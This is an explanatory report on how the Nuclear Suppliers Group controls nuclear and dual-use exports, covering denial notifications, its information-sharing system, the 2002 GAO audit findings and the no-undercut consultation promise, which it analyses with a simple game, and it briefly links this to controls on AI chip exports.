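# Denial notifications, no-undercut commitments and consensus in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and what they imply for AI exports

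## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and how it controls exports

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a voluntary group of 48 governments that agree on common rules for exporting nuclear material, reactors, and related equipment and know-how. The rules, which members call the Guidelines, are meant to let countries trade in nuclear technology for peaceful purposes without helping anyone build a nuclear weapon. Each government undertakes to apply the Guidelines, which are not themselves law, through its own legislation, and decides alone whether to license a given sale. The group dates from 1975, and its members include the United States, Russia, China and most of Europe.

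### Origins

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III.2, no party may supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, unless the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

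The treaty did not define which equipment counted, so fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to decide. The group's own history, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), describes the resulting "trigger list", so called because the export of anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards. The Zangger Committee was informal and its decisions were not legally binding. Each member declared separately that it would carry them out under its own export legislation. The NSG later took the same legal form. The committee's members also had a commercial aim, to meet the treaty's requirements "on a basis of fair commercial competition".

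In May 1974 India, which had never joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device. It had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. The Zangger list could not close this gap alone because it rested on the NPT, which France, a major supplier, had not signed. Tropepi (2026), speaking on behalf of the NSG's chair in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, pointed out that Article III.2 of the treaty also left out technology, such as reactor design information.

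Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, played a large part in bringing the suppliers together outside the treaty. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2014), a research institute in Washington, show that France's cooperation made the group possible. However, the French position also pushed the guidelines towards the weakest terms that all the suppliers would accept.

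Seven governments held the first meetings in London in 1975: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. By November they had finished negotiating a text with a two-page list of controlled items. According to the Wilson Center, which keeps an archive of the diplomatic papers, suppliers would require physical security for plants and materials, sell listed items only under IAEA safeguards, and ask buyers to promise not to make nuclear explosives. They would also show restraint with the most sensitive technologies.

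This text required inspection of what a supplier sold, but not of the rest of the buyer's nuclear programme. At a meeting in November 1976, Britain proposed that buyers should have to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, according to the archive summary of a confidential report by the meeting's chair, *Pages 2-3 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy* (2023). The American delegates answered that they could not agree to anything until the incoming Carter administration took office. The Guidelines that the IAEA published in 1978 as INFCIRC/254 did not include the wider rule, which the group adopted fourteen years later.

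The Guidelines stayed in place, but the members were inactive as a group from 1978 to 1991. They resumed work because Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while it was a party to the NPT. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains that much of the Iraqi effort went into buying dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The Guidelines did not cover these items, and Iraq meant to use them to build what it needed at home. A committee of the 1990 NPT review conference had also urged suppliers to coordinate their controls on goods outside Article III.2 and to sell only to countries that accepted safeguards on everything.

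Twenty-seven governments met in Warsaw from 31 March to 3 April 1992 and adopted a second set of guidelines, with a list of about 65 dual-use items. This followed a year of what the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) called intensive negotiations. The governments agreed to tell one another when they refused a dual-use export, and to consult before selling what another member had refused. They also made full-scope safeguards, the IAEA's inspection of all of a country's nuclear activities, a condition of significant new nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states.

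### The two sets of guidelines

Part 1 of the Guidelines covers goods made especially for nuclear use. Its Trigger List includes nuclear material, reactors, and plants for enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel and producing heavy water, along with the technology for each. Before licensing the sale of a complete reactor, for example, the exporting government should have formal assurances from the buyer's government that it will not use the reactor for any nuclear explosive and that any later recipient will accept the same terms. The two governments should also agree on how the buyer will protect the reactor against theft and sabotage.

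Paragraph 4(a) sets the most demanding condition. Under the 2016 edition, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), suppliers should transfer listed items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only once it has a safeguards agreement in force that covers all the nuclear material in its current and future peaceful activities. Suppose a country would let inspectors into an imported reactor but not into a second reactor it built itself. A seller could supply the imported reactor under the 1978 rule, but under the 1992 rule the seller should refuse until inspectors can enter both.

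The rule adds no new obligation for most buyers, because the NPT already requires its non-nuclear-weapon parties to accept such safeguards. It mainly affects India, Pakistan and Israel, which have nuclear weapons but never joined the treaty. They count as non-nuclear-weapon states under the rule because the treaty recognizes only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. The rule has exceptions for safety and for older agreements, and in 2008 the members made a separate one for India.

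Full-scope safeguards would not have stopped Iraq, which had accepted them. In 1994 the members therefore added the Non-Proliferation Principle. Under it, a supplier should license a sale only if it is satisfied that the goods will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, even if the buyer meets every formal condition. This makes part of the test a judgement about the buyer, and two honest governments can judge the same buyer differently.

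Part 2 covers dual-use items, where export decisions depend mostly on judgement. For example, the machine tools entry in the 2019 edition, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), covers lathes that can work on pieces more than 35 millimetres across, can take electronic controls that guide the cut along two or more axes at once, and can position themselves along any straight axis to better than 6 micrometres, less than a tenth of the width of a typical human hair. Aircraft and car-parts makers use such lathes, but a workshop could also use them to make parts for centrifuges or bombs. The entry excludes special-purpose tools that can make only gears, crankshafts, cutters or extruder screws.

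The Trigger List leaves more room for dispute than the Dual-Use List. Its entries are examples of what "especially designed or prepared" means, which governments have to interpret, whereas the Dual-Use List is definitive and sets numerical thresholds that an engineer can check. Under Part 2 of the Guidelines, a supplier should refuse a listed item if it is for a nuclear explosive or an uninspected nuclear plant, or if there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert it to one. Whether the buyer's country has full-scope safeguards is one of several factors in assessing that risk, not an absolute condition. Since 2004 the Guidelines have also contained a "catch-all", under which governments should require a licence even for an unlisted item if it is or may be intended for use in connection with a nuclear weapons programme.

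### One export, from application to licence

Suppose a British company receives an order for such a lathe from an engineering firm abroad. The company checks the *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), because the NSG's own list has no legal force in Britain. The UK list sets out the military and dual-use goods that need British authorisation, and machine tools belong in its materials processing category. The company finds its lathe there and applies to the British government for a licence.

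Officials then need a written statement from the buyer of what the lathe is for and where it will be installed, and a written assurance that neither it nor any copy will be used for a nuclear explosive or in an uninspected nuclear plant. They next consider the factors in Part 2. They ask whether the lathe suits the stated purpose and whether that purpose makes sense for this buyer. They also check whether the buyer has sought goods illegally or in secret before, whether anyone has already refused it a licence, and whether its government's export controls are good enough to stop the lathe being sold on. If the destination is a country that does not follow the Guidelines, Britain should also obtain a promise that nobody will re-export the lathe without British consent.

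A British official then approves or refuses the licence. If it is approved, the lathe ships. If it is refused, Britain notifies the other members. No other member has a vote. The latest revision of INFCIRC/539, the group's description of itself, is the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). It states that the NSG has no mechanism for limiting supply and takes no collective decisions on licence applications. It bases this on Article III.2 of the NPT, which places the duty on "each State Party". It also reports that members have refused few NPT parties and that almost all refusals have concerned countries with uninspected nuclear programmes.

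A reactor export follows the same route, but the paperwork also includes promises between governments. Exports from other members follow this route too, under each member's own law. China, for example, applies its controls through two sets of domestic regulations, one for nuclear exports and one for dual-use items (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2010).

A company that ships a controlled lathe without a licence breaks its own country's law and can face penalties, but the Guidelines do not legally bind governments. If a government licenses a sale they advise against, it breaks a political promise. It may also breach the NPT if it is a party and the exported item will not be under any safeguards, but much of what the Guidelines ask goes further than the treaty. NTI notes that the group has no formal mechanism to enforce compliance because it is not based on a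 treaty.

### How the group is organised

The members meet once a year in a plenary, which has overall responsibility and decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. The chair usually changes every year, and Argentina held it for 2025–26. Between plenaries, a standing body called the Consultative Group discusses the Guidelines and the lists, and it can refer engineering questions to a Technical Experts Group. A second standing body, the Information Exchange Meeting, meets just before the plenary so that governments can share what they know about suspicious purchasing. Licensing and enforcement officials report to it.

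The Group has no secretariat or general budget, and its members divide the administrative work among themselves. Japan's mission to the international organisations in Vienna is the point of contact, a role it took on for the dual-use rules in 1992. It keeps the official record, distributes documents and announces meetings. The United States runs the computer system on which members share information, and Germany hosts the public website. Meetings are confidential. According to the Group's self-description, which the IAEA circulated in May 2026, this makes frank discussion and therefore agreement easier.

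Members write agreed changes into national law at different times. The group posts amendments to its lists on its website after each plenary and sends them to the IAEA for formal publication every three years, most recently on 21 April 2026. Each government chooses whether to act on the website posting or wait for the IAEA publication, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) told diplomats in New York in May. For example, the 2025 plenary changed the temperature range for turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by expanding it, and added helium to the entry. A member that waits for the IAEA may still use the old entry months after another member has adopted the new one.

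Membership has grown from seven to 48. China joined in May 2004, and nobody has joined since Serbia in April 2013. A candidate should be able to supply listed goods, or at least have them pass through its territory, and should have working export controls and a good record under the NPT or an equivalent agreement. Most members are importers without a complete nuclear fuel industry. Governments outside the group can declare that they will follow the Guidelines anyway, as India and Pakistan did nine days apart in May 2016. Such a declaration gives them no rights in the group, and the members do not check whether they comply.

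### Other supplier groups and their common difficulty

Three other export control regimes work in much the same way. In the Australia Group (2026), 42 countries and the European Union coordinate controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons, while each makes its own licensing decisions. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles, drones and their components. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a wide range of dual-use goods, including electronics and computers. Its munitions list has 22 categories.

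All four depend on competitors turning down business together. A government that refuses a sale gives up revenue for its industry and often some influence with the buyer, and it gets nothing in return if a rival ships the same machine a month later. Refusing is worthwhile only if the other suppliers refuse too, and each of them is also tempted to sell. The governments in Warsaw recognized this and said in their 1992 statement that commercial competition must not compromise their shared aims, but they gave nobody the power to enforce it. Governments that want to keep advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, from particular buyers have the same problem whenever another country's companies can fill the order.

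## How a refused export licence is reported to the other members

Suppliers can act together in refusing exports only if each knows what the others have refused. In the NSG, they learn this from denial notifications, which a government sends to the other members after refusing to license a particular export. Suppose Britain refuses the lathe order described earlier because its officials do not believe the engineering firm's account of what it plans to make. Manufacturers in Germany and Japan sell similar lathes. If Britain does not report the refusal and the firm then orders from Germany, a German official will assess the order without knowing that Britain refused the first one, and perhaps without the information that worried the British.

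### From the refusal to the notice

At the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *International Seminar on the Role of Export Controls in Nuclear Non-Proliferation* (1997), Roger Heathcote, who ran British export licensing in the 1990s, described how Britain decided whether to license an export. Officials asked other departments, mainly the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence, about the strategic and political consequences of allowing it. They tried to decide within 20 working days, and an exporter could appeal against a refusal.

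Heathcote put British applications to export NSG goods at about 200 a year and refusals at about ten, split fairly evenly between the two parts of the Guidelines. No more than one or two refusals a year concerned buyers in countries that had joined the NPT. The notification system covers refusals under Part 2, so Britain would have sent the group about five notices a year, though its companies could supply almost every stage of the nuclear fuel cycle.

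Members must send denial notifications under a Memorandum of Understanding that they adopted with the dual-use guidelines in 1992. A working group had agreed the draft that January in Interlaken, Switzerland. According to NonProArchive's *Pages 43-44 from FCO 177-695* (2023), which summarises a British Foreign Office letter about the draft, the new arrangement would run a denial notification procedure, and participating governments could keep out others they considered undesirable. Control over entry matters because every new member can see which exports the others have refused.

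The Memorandum is a political commitment, like the Guidelines. In notes dated 3 April 1992, governments said they would act in accordance with the Guidelines, the list and the Memorandum when considering a dual-use export. Russia's note followed on 16 June. The American Society of International Law printed the Memorandum that year from a text the US State Department provided. At the 1997 seminar, Carlton Thorne, the American official who had chaired the working group, explained that the IAEA did not publish the Memorandum with the Guidelines because it concerned only the governments that had subscribed to the dual-use arrangement. Earlier that year the members had confirmed that anyone could have a copy.

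The group's guidance calls for "prompt" notification, according to *Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (2002), a study by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The NSG had not specified how many days that meant. A British official who took six weeks to send the lathe notice would have missed no fixed deadline, although six weeks is long enough for the firm to place another order.

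### What a notice covers

The lathe is on the Dual-Use List, so Britain should report the refusal. If Britain had used its catch-all power to stop an unlisted machine, reporting would have been optional, since GAO found that members reported such refusals only voluntarily. Yet a notice might be especially useful in such cases. A government usually stops an unlisted item because it knows something about the buyer, and other governments have no list entry to prompt them to look.

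The practice for Trigger List items is different. *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*, a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a 1992 rule for exceptional exports to countries without full-scope safeguards. A member that intends to authorise or deny such an export should inform the other members and, "if appropriate", consult them. It therefore informs them before it decides, whereas under Part 2 it reports a refusal it has already made.

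The different treatment probably reflects how the two parts worked in 1992. Thorne described the original Part 1 test, whether the buyer's country had a full-scope safeguards agreement in force, as totally objective. Any official could look that up, so a British notice would have added little. Part 2 decisions depended on suspicions about particular buyers, which other governments could not look up. The difference narrowed in 1994, when the Non-Proliferation Principle brought such judgements into Part 1.

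The notices are secret, but some of their contents are clear from how governments use them. A notice has to identify the buyer, because the Part 1 Guidelines refer to "entities" that are the object of notices. It also has to identify the goods and the country, because officials use the collected notices to trace who is trying to buy what. GAO also found a "notification date" on NSG notices. At the time, some members wanted the notices to contain more information, but Russia resisted.

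Notices can also lapse or be out of date. Paragraph 6 of Part 1, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group publishes it, refers to "active" denial notifications, which implies that others are no longer active. Heathcote told the seminar that officials reviewed denials periodically, but did not give the interval. A review protects the buyer as well as the supplier, because the engineering firm might change owners, or later prove that it makes car parts, and an old notice would otherwise keep counting against it. Neither Heathcote's talk nor the self-description that the IAEA circulated in 2026 gives a fixed lifetime for a notice or describes how a member renews or withdraws one.

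### The NSG Information Sharing System

When the arrangement began in 1993, the Japanese mission in Vienna passed information between the governments. Tadeusz Strulak, the Polish ambassador who had chaired the Warsaw meeting, wrote that year that members wanted a computerised system to speed this up. An official at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that the NSG Information Sharing System (NISS) dated from about 1993. Thorne reported in October 1997 that almost all members had it, as a supplement to diplomatic channels.

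Brazil had received its installation of the system that July. Carmen Moura, a Brazilian diplomat, told the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) seminar that the Secretariat for Strategic Affairs, an office under the president, operated it. The foreign ministry and the nuclear energy commission also worked on NSG matters, so an official handling a licence application may have to ask a colleague in another office to check the system.

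The United States still runs NISS, and the system's login page has an address at Lawrence Livermore, another US weapons laboratory. Only NSG delegates may log in, and they agree on entry to keep all the information confidential. Thorne said in 1997 that the notices are kept secret because publishing them would alert the buyer "of the need to be more deceptive". The engineering firm will learn from the British company that it is not getting its lathe. But if it ordered through a trading company, it may not know that British officials have linked it to the order, and a public notice would reveal that.

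Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether members report what they should. The rules are public, but the notices, the database and most of the figures by country are not. GAO's published report omits the name of every reporting country except the United States, because the information was classified.

To change who received the notices, Thorne proposed opening the NSG to any government that declared it would follow the Guidelines, without requiring the members' agreement. A government that refused a licence would then have chosen whether to notify everyone, and would have sent its notices directly to other governments instead of through the Japanese mission. Britain could then have withheld the lathe notice from a government it distrusted. But the firm could have taken its order to that country, where officials would have known nothing about the refusal. The members still admit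 new governments by consensus.

An electronic system made a large difference to speed. GAO compared how the four export control regimes circulated notices in 2002:

| Regime | How notices reached members | How quickly | Deadline for reporting a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSG | Electronically | Two days on average | None |
| Australia Group | On paper | Weekly | None |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | On paper | Monthly | None |
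| Wassenaar Arrangement | Electronically | Unknown | 60 days for more sensitive items; six-monthly batches for the rest |

The two days began when the system received a notice, not when a member refused the licence. If Britain refused the lathe on 1 March and sent its notice on 15 April, the other members would have had it on about 17 April. The chair of one regime told GAO that even a month's delay gave a country more than enough time to find another source. On that view, the electronic system had solved the smaller part of the problem, since the longest wait could come before a member submitted its notice.

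### When the buyer tries another country

Suppose the British notice is in the system when the engineering firm orders a similar lathe from a German company. The German company applies for a licence, and the licensing officer, or a colleague with access, searches NISS for the buyer's name and finds the British notice. Germany has promised to consult Britain before approving the sale, though the notice does not oblige it to refuse. The exchange can also help the buyer. Heathcote pointed out that information from other members might lead a government to allow an export.

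The search is harder if the firm has hidden its involvement. Strulak described buyers who concealed the true end-use of goods or shipped them through third countries. If the German order comes from a trading company in a different country, a search for the engineering firm's name will find nothing. The officer would have to look for other similarities, such as several recent refusals of the same type of lathe. US officials showed GAO such searches, using NISS to look for patterns among suspect buyers and for countries that were seeking goods from one member after another.

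When GAO requested notices, State Department staff retrieved those in the NSG and Wassenaar systems in minutes, but took six months to retrieve those for the missile regime and the Australia Group, which were kept on paper. Staff had to search drawers of files by hand, and new staff could not readily find papers that absent colleagues had filed.

An empty search result can mean that Britain never received an application from the firm, that it refused one but has not yet reported it, or that it approved one, since members do not report approvals to the NSG. The German officer cannot tell which from the search and has to decide on the other evidence.

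If Germany also refuses, it sends its own notice. Under paragraph 6 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Part 1 Guidelines, members should exercise particular restraint in exporting sensitive facilities and technology to a country where more than one member has an active notice against a buyer. The main examples are plants for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. Two refused lathe orders could therefore make every member more cautious about selling that country an enrichment plant.

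### What auditors found in 2002

GAO studied the four regimes between August 2001 and September 2002 for two US senators. Its staff used each regime's lists of notices to count how many each country had sent and to identify the members that had sent none. They met officials from eight governments as well as regime representatives in Paris, Vienna and Canberra. They also tried to measure how long members took to report a refusal, but most of the regimes' records did not allow it.

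The auditors had to request all regime documents through the State Department, which took months to release many of them. More importantly, they had no access to other governments' licensing files, so they could count the notices that France, for example, had sent, but not the applications it had refused. The study is therefore good evidence of which governments reported refusals, but much weaker evidence of which ones failed to.

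The four regimes' lists contained 951 notices. Three countries had sent 66 per cent of them, leaving about 320 from all other members. The lists covered different periods because the regimes had started keeping notices at different times. The share of members that had never reported a refusal ranged from 45 per cent in one regime to 65 per cent in another. GAO did not name these two regimes, so neither percentage can be assigned to the NSG.

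These numbers describe the system in 2002, when the NSG had 40 members and China was not among them. The group's 2026 description of itself, published by the IAEA, explains the notification procedure but does not give the number of refusals or of members that report them.

The auditors could compare refusals with notices only for their own government. They found that since 1996 the United States had refused 27 licences for goods on the Australia Group's list and had reported none of them to the group. The destinations included China, India and Syria, and 15 of the licences were for chemicals that could be used to make toxic agents. The State Department replied that it had no duty to report the refusals, because the government had made them for reasons other than chemical and biological weapons. Officials of the Australia Group's secretariat disagreed, saying that members should report every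 refusal of a listed item, whatever the reason.

The department could explain only some of the unreported refusals. Its officials showed that five involved buyers the United States had already named in earlier notices. But they also produced documents showing that the government had reviewed another 13 for chemical or biological weapons concerns, and they could not explain why it had not reported those. This failure occurred in a different regime, and the United States had sent many notices to the other three regimes. Even so, it shows that a large, well-staffed licensing system can leave refusals unreported, so it is unsafe to treat another member's silence as proof that it refused nothing.

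### Refusals that never become notices

Some governments stop sales without a formal refusal, which leaves them nothing to report. US, foreign and regime officials told GAO that several countries, including Australia, France and Japan, informally discouraged exporters from applying for licences they would probably not get. In the lathe example, a company would telephone the licensing office, hear that its chances were poor, and drop the order. The buyer would get no lathe, but no notice would go out, and the next government would not learn of the attempted purchase.

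The United States did not report a refusal until the exporter had finished an appeal or given up the right to one. Waiting protects the buyer from a notice based on a decision that officials later reverse, but it leaves the other members uninformed when the buyer is most likely to be looking for another seller. In August 2002, Commerce Department officials recommended notifying the relevant regime as soon as the government told the exporter it intended to refuse the licence. The State Department suggested asking the exporter to forgo an appeal, or circulating a provisional notice until the decision was final. GAO made the same recommendation as the Commerce officials.

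Inconsistent dates hide the length of these delays. One NSG member might enter the day it refused the licence as the "notification date", while another entered the day it sent the notice. Under the second practice, the British refusal of 1 March would be dated 15 April, and the record would not show the six-week delay. The State Department's data for the missile regime recorded only the month of a refusal. Agreeing on a common definition would have taken the members almost no effort, and without one they could not tell whether anyone was reporting promptly.

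A deadline alone would not have been enough. The Wassenaar Arrangement had one, and GAO calculated that members submitted only about 36 per cent of their notices on time between 1997 and 2001. The Wassenaar secretariat objected that staff were still entering old notices into its new database and that any analysis before early 2003 would be flawed. Even so, the dates in Wassenaar's records made it possible to attempt the calculation.

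### Members that report nothing

A government may also have sent no notices because it has had nothing to refuse. In 1997, Moura told the Nuclear Suppliers Group seminar that Brazil, which had only recently joined the group, had not refused any exports so far, though it might manufacture nuclear-related goods in future.

Heathcote's figures for Britain imply about 100 individual applications a year for dual-use goods and about five refusals. A country with a twentieth of that trade would receive about five applications a year. If it refused them at the British rate, it would send one notice every four years on average, and could go a decade without sending any. Many NSG members export much less than Britain, so even if every member followed the rules, one would expect roughly this pattern, with many of them sending no notices for years.

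Officials gave GAO the same explanation, guessing that the members that sent no notices had received few applications or had not refused any. An analysis of one regime's notices in 2000 had recommended finding out why members sent so few, but GAO saw no evidence that anyone had done so.

Some governments may instead not have been examining exports closely enough to refuse any. According to the State Department, Belarus was not adequately enforcing its export controls when it joined the NSG in 2000. Other members cannot tell from the notices alone whether a country is like this or is careful but has little to sell. They could tell from licensing records, which would show how many applications each government had received and what it had done with them. GAO recommended that the regimes set minimum standards for national export control systems and periodically assess every member against them.

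## The promise to consult before selling what another member has refused

Under the no-undercut commitment, an NSG member must consult another member before approving an export that the other has refused. If Britain has refused the lathe and the engineering firm then orders a similar one from a German company, German officials have to speak to British officials before they issue a licence. The commitment requires only consultation, so the Germans can still issue the licence if the British object.

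### What the members promised

The members made this promise in Warsaw in 1992. Britain had asked the working group drafting the dual-use rules whether a common list and guidelines would be enough, or whether members also needed consultations, exchanges of information and denial notifications. According to *Pages 54-57 from FCO 177-96* (2023), an archive summary of the British statement, Britain suggested that guidelines alone might not keep sensitive goods from the countries the controls targeted. Honest governments can judge the same buyer differently, and a buyer refused by some can still get the goods if one is willing to sell.

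According to the group's description of itself, published by the IAEA, the members decided that when one of them has refused a dual-use export, the others will not approve it "without first consulting with the State that issued the notification".

The published Part 2 rules are looser than the 1992 promise, under which another member's notice is enough to require a consultation. Under paragraph 8 of an earlier edition of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*, suppliers should exchange information and consult one another "as necessary and appropriate", so each government can decide when to do so. Governments that follow the Guidelines from outside the group, such as India's, do not receive the notices, so they could not keep the 1992 promise.

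American officials have described the commitment in stronger terms. BXA, then the export licensing bureau of the US Commerce Department, wrote in its 1999 annual report that other members should honour a denial notification but could consult if they disagreed with it. On that reading, German officials should expect to refuse the lathe too unless they have a reason not to. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) on the group does not mention consultation and describes the policy as a way for other members to learn of a refusal so that they can refuse as well.

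Both descriptions may be accurate about what usually happens, since most members would probably turn down a buyer in a country with an uninspected nuclear programme anyway. But Germany could sell the lathe without breaking the promise, as long as it had properly consulted Britain first.

### From the second order to a decision

Once the German licensing officer has found the British notice, the officer must first decide whether the new order is for the same thing Britain refused. GAO described the NSG commitment in 2002 as covering a "similar item". The Australia Group's test is narrower, since its members must consult only before licensing an export that is "essentially identical" to a refused one.

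Neither test can require the same product, because no German lathe will match a British one in every detail. A German lathe of nearly the same size and accuracy, for the same engineering firm, should meet both tests. A much less accurate lathe that is still on the Dual-Use List might count as similar but not as essentially identical. If the firm ordered a vacuum pump instead, neither test would require a consultation, though the British notice would still give Germany good reason to contact Britain.

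If the test for whether a proposed sale matches the refused one is narrow, a buyer can avoid a consultation by changing the specification, but a broad test may leave officials discussing for weeks sales that have little to do with the original refusal.

Under the Australia Group's rule, the duty to consult ends once the refusal expires or the member that issued it withdraws it. The duty also begins only when the refusing member notifies the others. If Britain took six weeks to send its notice, Germany could have licensed the second lathe in the meantime without breaking any promise.

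If the orders match, German officials tell their British counterparts about the application and ask why Britain refused the earlier one. This may be the hardest step, because the British may not be able to give their reasons. *Strengthening Multilateral Export Controls* (Beck, Craft and colleagues, 2002), which drew on interviews and surveys of more than a hundred officials and outside experts, found that only a few members gathered intelligence on weapons programmes. The agencies that held this intelligence did not want to reveal their sources, and they doubted that every other member could keep a secret. Diplomats therefore often had to warn about a buyer without being able to give evidence.

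Officials from smaller members complained to the same researchers that they could not check such claims. Some suspected that the larger countries wanted more restraint than security required and cared too little about other countries' trade. A refusal is some evidence against that suspicion. Britain has already stopped its own company from filling the lathe order, so it is unlikely to be objecting in order to win the business.

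The conversation can also change the British view. If German officials have visited the firm and seen it making car parts, Britain may withdraw its notice, and companies from both countries can then compete for the order. If the British evidence is convincing, Germany refuses the sale as well. Germany could also approve the sale on conditions, such as allowing German officials to check where the firm installs the lathe.

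If the two governments still disagree, Germany decides. The group's 2026 description of itself gives no deadline for Britain's reply and no procedure for settling the dispute. Britain can protest through diplomatic channels, but it would struggle to accuse Germany of a violation. One official told Beck and colleagues that, because the regimes are informal, exports could only be called "inconsistent" with their guidelines.

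If Germany makes the sale after consultation fails, Britain also finds it harder to refuse the next order. The engineering firm still gets its lathe, so the British refusal has achieved little except to send the order to Germany. The British manufacturer can point this out the next time officials want it to turn down business.

### Why suppliers need the promise

A simple game with two suppliers and illustrative numbers shows why each government would want this promise from the other, and why each might be tempted to break it. An order is worth 10 to the country that wins it. If the buyer gets the machine, both countries suffer a security loss of 6, whichever of them sold it. If both offer to sell, each has an even chance of winning the order, so each gains 5 from it on average, before the security loss.

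| | Germany refuses | Germany offers to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Britain refuses | Britain 0, Germany 0 | Britain −6, Germany +4 |
| Britain offers to sell | Britain +4, Germany −6 | Britain −1, Germany −1 |

A country that sells alone earns 10 and bears a cost of 6, for a net gain of 4. If both countries offer, each earns 5 and still bears the cost of 6, for a net loss of 1.

Germany does better by offering to sell, whether or not Britain offers. If Britain refuses, Germany gets 4 by offering and 0 by refusing. If Britain offers, the buyer will get the machine anyway, and Germany gets −1 by offering and −6 by refusing. Offering is therefore the dominant choice for Germany, and it is for Britain too. The two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both offer and each gets −1, although each would get 0 if both refused.

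Now suppose that both countries have made the no-undercut promise and Britain has refused the order. If Germany sells without consulting Britain, Britain finds out with probability p, and Germany then suffers a loss L. Germany can expect 4 − pL from selling and 0 from refusing. Refusing is better for Germany only if L is greater than 4/p.

The loss has to exceed 20, twice the value of the order, if the chance of discovery is 0.2, but only 5 if the chance is 0.8. A group that cannot punish its members severely can therefore still deter undercutting by making it easy to detect.

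The NSG cannot fine anyone, so the loss has to come from how other governments react. Britain might stop holding back. If both countries then offered to sell on every later order of this kind, each would get −1 per order instead of 0, so a loss of 5 would take five orders and a loss of 20 would take twenty. Britain refused about five dual-use exports a year in the 1990s. Even if Germany could have supplied all of them, the larger loss would have taken four years to build up, and a government that wants a sale now may not care much about a loss that slow.

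If Germany consults Britain before licensing the lathe, Britain can object while Germany can still refuse the sale. Germany may also learn that the sale would harm its own security more than it thought. Suppose it had put that harm at 6, and British evidence persuades it that the figure is 12. Selling alone would then give Germany −2, and it would refuse even without the threat of a penalty.

The game includes only two suppliers, both of which have made the promise. If a third country outside the group is certain to sell the machine, the sale will harm both members' security whatever they do, and refusing only loses them the revenue. This was a practical problem in 2002. The State Department told GAO that weapons programmes obtained the great majority of listed goods from countries outside the regimes, and gave China and North Korea as examples. China joined the NSG in 2004, which brought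 its dual-use sales under the promise.

### Approvals that members do not report

The chance of discovery is probably low, because members do not report the dual-use exports they approve. If Germany licensed the lathe without consulting, the British notice would stay in the database and no German entry would appear beside it. Britain might hear of the sale from its own manufacturer or an intelligence agency, or it might never hear of it.

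GAO concluded that, without information on approvals, it was difficult to assess whether members were keeping the promise. The regimes had no monitoring system and relied on diplomatic pressure and occasional intelligence. Officials from several governments told the auditors that it was sometimes impossible to know whether a government had been aware of a transfer. Even if a British agent saw the German lathe in the firm's workshop, Britain might not be able to prove that Germany had undercut it, because the German company could have shipped the lathe without a licence.

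In May 2002 the United States proposed that NSG members should have to report approvals as well as denials. In September members discussed whether this was feasible, but the State Department could not tell GAO whether or when it would happen, because members were worried about proprietary information. A useful report would identify the buyer, the machine and the date, so officials in 39 other governments, many with manufacturers of their own to support, could have seen who a German company's customers were.

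One State Department official told GAO that the regimes did not need this information to identify undercutting. The official said members were "self-policing" and kept the promise on the basis of trust.

The department itself was divided. On 11 October 2002, one of its senior non-proliferation officials said that members should share more information about their export approvals so that they could check compliance with the no-undercut promise. Five days later, the department told the auditors in its written reply that it did not necessarily see the value of sharing information on approved American exports. GAO pointed out the contradiction in its published response.

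Trust is enough when a government already thinks a sale would be dangerous, because it would refuse even without the promise. The promise matters most when a government would rather sell, which is also when trust is least reliable. A member's past consultations don't show that it has always kept the promise. Britain, for example, knows each time Germany has consulted it, but not whether Germany ever failed to consult when it should have.

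Nuclear suppliers have reported approvals to one another under other arrangements. The Zangger Committee's own history, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, describes a system that its members agreed in 1974. Each April they exchange confidential returns listing their actual exports, or the licences they have issued, to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT. NSG members also agreed in 2008 to tell one another which Trigger List exports to India they approve. The group says they have done so at every regular plenary and Consultative Group meeting since.

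Many of the same governments have therefore agreed to report approvals when the reports covered specialised nuclear goods and very few buyers. Reporting on machine tools would be more work, because ordinary manufacturers all over the world buy them. Annual returns would also be too slow to help with the lathe, since if Germany sold it in May, Britain would learn about it the following April.

Beck and colleagues recommended that all the regimes consider sharing approvals as well as refusals, in a form that protected business confidentiality but let members follow what outside buyers were acquiring. Members could report only the approvals that match another member's active denial notice. Few sales would qualify, so most customer lists would stay private, but a government that had deliberately skipped the consultation would have reason to skip the report too. If members instead reported every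 approval of an export to a country outside the group, Britain could search the reports for the engineering firm, and Germany would have to falsify its report to hide the sale.

The American proposal does not seem to have led to a general rule. The group's 2026 description of itself mentions reporting approvals only in connection with India.

### The rule in other regimes and in the European Union

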